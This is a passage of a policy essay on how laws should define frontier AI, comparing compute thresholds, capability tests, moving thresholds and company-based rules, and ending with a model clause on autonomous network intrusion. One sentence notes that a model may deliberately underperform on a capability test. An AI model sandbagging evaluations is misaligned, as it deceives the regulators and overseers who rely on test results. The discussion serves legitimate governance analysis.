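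Defenders of compute thresholds want a rule that works before a dangerous model exists. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, focuses on "anticipated" risks, those from abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire. The leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so such abilities will probably appear first in the largest training runs. A regulator could set the threshold just above the compute used to train the best existing models and test every model that exceeds it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise the threshold for the next generation. Any restrictions would depend on the test results rather than on a model's size alone.

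The count is available early. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, another outside study for the JRC, think a developer will usually know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. Outsiders can then check the figure against the chip-hours used, or they can use the approximation

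C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training computation, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation. Even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough for A, which used 30 times the European figure, but an outsider's estimate for B could fall on either side of 10^25.

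Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold spares startups and universities. Transformer argues that measuring dangerous abilities directly, as some critics prefer, would force every developer to pay for lengthy tests. It also considers other filters worse than compute. The number of users, for example, is known only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

Requiring a full evaluation of every model would be expensive, but a regulator could screen models with a cheap test first. Suppose, with made-up figures, that developers release 1,000 models a year and a full evaluation costs $200,000. Evaluating them all would cost $200 million. If a compute threshold selected 15 of them, evaluating those would cost $3 million. If every model instead took a $2,000 automated test, and the top 5% went on to a full evaluation, the total would be $12 million. That is four times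 as much as using the compute threshold, but the regulator would have a chance of finding B and D. It would probably still miss C, because a cheap test would not allow 200 attempts.

Critics reply that a model's size is a poor predictor of even the newest abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o1. It outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

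They add that legislators would have to settle many questions about what to count. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, which repeats some of the work. A model may go on learning after release. A large model might discover a network design that lets its developer train a powerful successor below the threshold, and the law would have to specify whether it covers the successor too. If American states answered such questions differently, the same model could be regulated in one state but not in another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a count that leaves out repeated computation and abandoned branches of training would let developers avoid oversight of much of their work.

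A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. By the end of 2028, they forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, both with 90% confidence. Such forecasts are very uncertain. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25.

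The chosen figure also goes out of date quickly. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a figure above the frontier covers novel abilities that are hard to predict, while one below it is more cautious but may burden developers needlessly. In March 2025, the paper gave 10^26 as the figure above the frontier. But Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 the month before.

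Transformer's argument withstands much of this criticism, since a filter need not be exact. But it supports only watching for the first appearance of an ability. The article expressly sets aside what to do when the ability spreads to smaller models, and B, C and D fall under that question. Ansari similarly accepts training compute as a first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

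### Naming the routes

Adding a list of routes to the compute figure covers B and D and keeps most of the certainty, because developers know before training what data and which teacher they plan to use. But the list also covers harmless models that share a route with dangerous ones, such as a small student model that only writes captions, and the regulator would have to test or exempt them.

The greater weakness is that drafters can list only the routes they know about. The list in the table omits C, and adding tools and repeated attempts would still leave gaps. Maldonado mentions quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, and pruning, which removes the less important ones. Both produce a smaller model that keeps much of the original's behaviour. Each new route would need another amendment and its own method of counting. Lawmakers may also lose interest in the list. According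 to Maldonado, New York's legislature removed its clause on distilled models in March 2026 in favour of California's wording.

### Defining the ability directly

A functional definition does not need to list the routes to a capability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed figure for parameters or training compute. It adds that the boundary changes with tools, permissions and operating environments, so its definition can include a system like C.

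In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Kevin Frazier argues that Congress should regulate particular new abilities, such as designing pathogens, and leave ordinary AI products to existing law. He would focus on abilities that let malicious people do what was previously impossible or impractical for them. He concedes that people may disagree about borderline cases. For example, AI can infer a chronic illness from someone's internet searches, which some would call a new kind of threat to privacy and others a stronger version of an old one.

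A legal duty needs a clear boundary, which in practice means a published test. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position can't tell what it would have to change to get its model released.

Even with a published test, developers would not know before training whether the law applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. A thief could steal the weights before anyone had run the test. A purely functional trigger would also give developers a reason not to investigate their own models. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. A model may also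 do badly in a test on purpose, so a low score does not always mean low ability.

The duty to test should therefore depend on something other than the test's result, because otherwise a developer could avoid every duty by never testing its model.

### A presumption and an equivalence clause

A presumption based on training compute solves this problem for large models. Developers who use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model know in advance that the law will apply, and they have a reason to test the model because good evidence can remove it from the category. Some harmless models fall under the law at first, but their developers' main burden is rebutting the presumption.

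The threshold relies on the equivalence clause to cover smaller models. Transformer calls this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge" but says such compromises are sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry. The clause can cover the specialist D as well as B only if it compares models' network intrusion capabilities.

The wording also affects what E's developer must show to rebut the presumption. Showing that E fails on new networks would be enough under a clause on intrusion, but not under a general comparison.

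The regulator still has to find the smaller models. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for the amount of computation its developer reported. They propose this to detect false reports, but it would also draw attention to B, whose developer reported honestly. It would miss D because D scores low on general benchmarks, so the regulator would have to rely on whistleblowers, reports of attacks or the company's own advertising. This form of rule costs less than testing everything, but it will miss specialist models that nobody reports, and a small developer can't be sure before training that the regulator will leave its model alone.

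### Fixed and moving levels

A threshold's level can stay fixed or move with the best models, whatever the threshold measures. The Frontier Model Forum uses a moving level. Its definition, quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing*, covers general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been widely used for at least 12 months. Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold based on compute, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. Erben and colleagues want compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators can evaluate only a limited number.

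The number stays manageable because older models leave the category. Suppose A is the largest training run so far, so the threshold is 3×10^25 FLOP, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. The threshold will pass A after

log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years,

or about 17 months. As under the AI Act's relative definition, A will then leave the category although it is no less capable than before. If the developer's duty to guard the weights depends on this threshold, the duty will end even if the model is exactly as dangerous.

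One argument for releasing A from the rules is that defenders will have had time to prepare. Another is that regulators will have learned more about it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* draws a comparison with the Toxic Substances Control Act, an American law that requires a licence to make any "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on the government's list of substances already made in the country. AI models could similarly leave the frontier category once regulators understood their abilities and risks. Familiarity may justify investigating A less, but its weights should still be guarded, because a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

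How far defenders can catch up depends on the danger. Software makers can often repair a flaw quickly, while protecting a population from a new pathogen takes much longer. For network intrusion, a law can make the threshold rise as defences improve by requiring that AI systems be tested against networks defended as real ones are at the time. A system would then leave the category only when it could no longer break into enough of those networks.

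Moving thresholds also make planning harder, because a developer can't tell whether it is over one without knowing its competitors' results. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could disclose information selectively to influence a threshold tied to the largest training run. Such a threshold rises as training runs grow, but it doesn't account for better algorithms.

Maldonado recommends a dynamic, capability-based definition that would identify both the current frontier and the greatest future risks. These aims differ, so a legislature that cares about both needs two thresholds. Regulators can use a moving threshold to choose which models to investigate first and a fixed one to determine which models need safeguards.

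### Rules that attach to companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, rather than the model, the main trigger for regulation. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants.

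One argument for regulating AI companies as a whole is that they resemble banks. American law regulates medicines one product at a time, because a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so many banking rules apply to the whole bank. An AI company can likewise create risks that no test of a single model would reveal. It may let a foreign government steal an important algorithm or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may also combine a capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology with a weaker model that knows the subject.

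Rules that apply to companies rather than individual models avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one, because a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it is building. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, so it would know in advance whether the rules apply, and small companies would not have to pay for tests. The group of leading companies also changes more slowly than the group of leading models, so the threshold should need fewer updates. A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but American banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

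The weakness of company rules is that they can miss some models. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, training B costs about $8 million, C's model about $6 million and D about $200,000. The sample statute also counts only spending on broadly capable models, so a company could spend any amount on specialized models like D without reaching the threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size. Small companies such as DeepSeek can produce influential models, and a measure such as headcount could cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending excludes most of those firms, but it may still miss small companies that produce influential models.

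Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose their own risks, but they have no good answer to the risk from models behind the frontier. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones on general tests, so legislators may need an answer soon.

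A mixed rule would help. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that company-wide duties could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. They would also cautiously consider a rule for any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, which could cover the makers of B and D. Company rules therefore work best as an addition to a capability threshold, for duties such as checking staff and protecting algorithms.

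### Keeping the threshold up to date

American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a technical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers make it possible to replace the metric as well as change the number.

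Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the European threshold twice a year. They would also publish forecasts of future levels so that developers can plan their training runs, which take two to six months. But companies might time their projects around predictable reviews, so Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that could act at any time, although a change might then surprise a developer in the middle of a project.

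In the United States, changing a federal regulation usually takes much longer than six months. The agency must publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then normally wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. The process can last from several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will fall about fivefold during an 18-month process. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Congress could also set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

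The courts have made it riskier for agencies to interpret vague definitions. Until 2024, federal courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. A federal statute regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Energy Department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition as reasonable. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better. A federal law might copy SB 1047's clause on models that perform as well as a model trained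 with 10^26 operations did in 2024. If an agency then calculated a lower compute figure for 2028 without express authority, a court could likewise decide for itself what the clause meant.

Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly authorising an agency to define a term and update the definition. But if the agency can change only the compute figure, it may be unable to respond when compute stops being a useful measure. If its authority is very broad, opponents may invoke the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first applied by name in 2022. The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. A good compromise is a statute that defines the dangerous ability and its level, and expressly lets the agency choose and replace the methods for measuring it.

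### A model clause

The following clause combines a functional definition with a presumption based on compute. Its figures are only examples.

1. This Act applies to any AI system, however its developer made it, that can take control of a computer network without the owner's permission and without human help.
2. A system has this ability if it takes control of at least half of the networks in the agency's test.
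3. The test uses at least 100 simulated networks that the developer has not seen. Their set-ups and defences represent those of hospitals and water companies at the date of the test.
4. For each network, testers may use any publicly available tools, up to 200 attempts and up to $500 of computation. They may also spend up to $10,000 on fine-tuning a model.
5. The agency presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the ability, unless its developer submits contrary results from an approved independent tester. The agency may test any other system that it has reasonable grounds to suspect of having the ability.
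6. By 1 January and 1 July each year, the agency reviews parts 3 to 5, and it may change or replace any figure or method in them. The legislature reviews parts 1 and 2 every three years.

Part 1 states the ability without mentioning a route, so A, B, C and D can all qualify. Part 1 leaves out a system that cannot complete an intrusion alone but would make an unskilled attacker dangerous. A clause on biological weapons would have to measure uplift instead, and each further danger would need its own clause. If a user assembles a system from several suppliers' parts, the Act would also have to specify who bears the duties.

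The level in part 2 is partly arbitrary, since a system that can take control of a fifth of all hospital networks is also alarming. Luck also affects the result. With 100 networks, a system whose true success rate is 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching the level. With 400 networks, that chance falls to about 2.5%, but the test costs four times as much.

The conditions in part 3 expose memorisation, because E has not seen the test networks. But E will still pass, as it should, if it has memorised a set-up that most hospitals use. The level also changes as real defences change, not as the best models improve. The weak point is realism, because simulated networks may lack staff who would notice an intruder and respond. The agency also has to keep the networks secret and replace them if they leak.

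Part 4 lists the permitted aids, so the threshold covers C if its 200 attempts cost $400, as supposed earlier. The allowance for fine-tuning extends coverage to models that have the ability but refuse to use it. Any budget will still miss some systems. An attacker with a valuable target may spend far more than $500, and someone may write a better tool the day after the test.

Part 5 sets out the evidence. Developers of large models know before training that the presumption will apply, and they gain nothing by not testing. Small developers don't have this incentive to test, and the agency may never hear of a specialist like D. The phrase "reasonable grounds" will also lead to disputes, so the agency should publish examples, such as scores that are unusually high for the reported computation, or advertisements that offer automated hacking.

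The review in part 6 depends on the agency having enough expert staff, and a company may challenge a change of method in court. The Act also needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses a review. The final version of SB 1047 would have kept its original figures in force if the state agency had not set new ones by 2027. A similar provision here would avoid a gap in the law, but it would also leave an outdated test in use until the agency acted.
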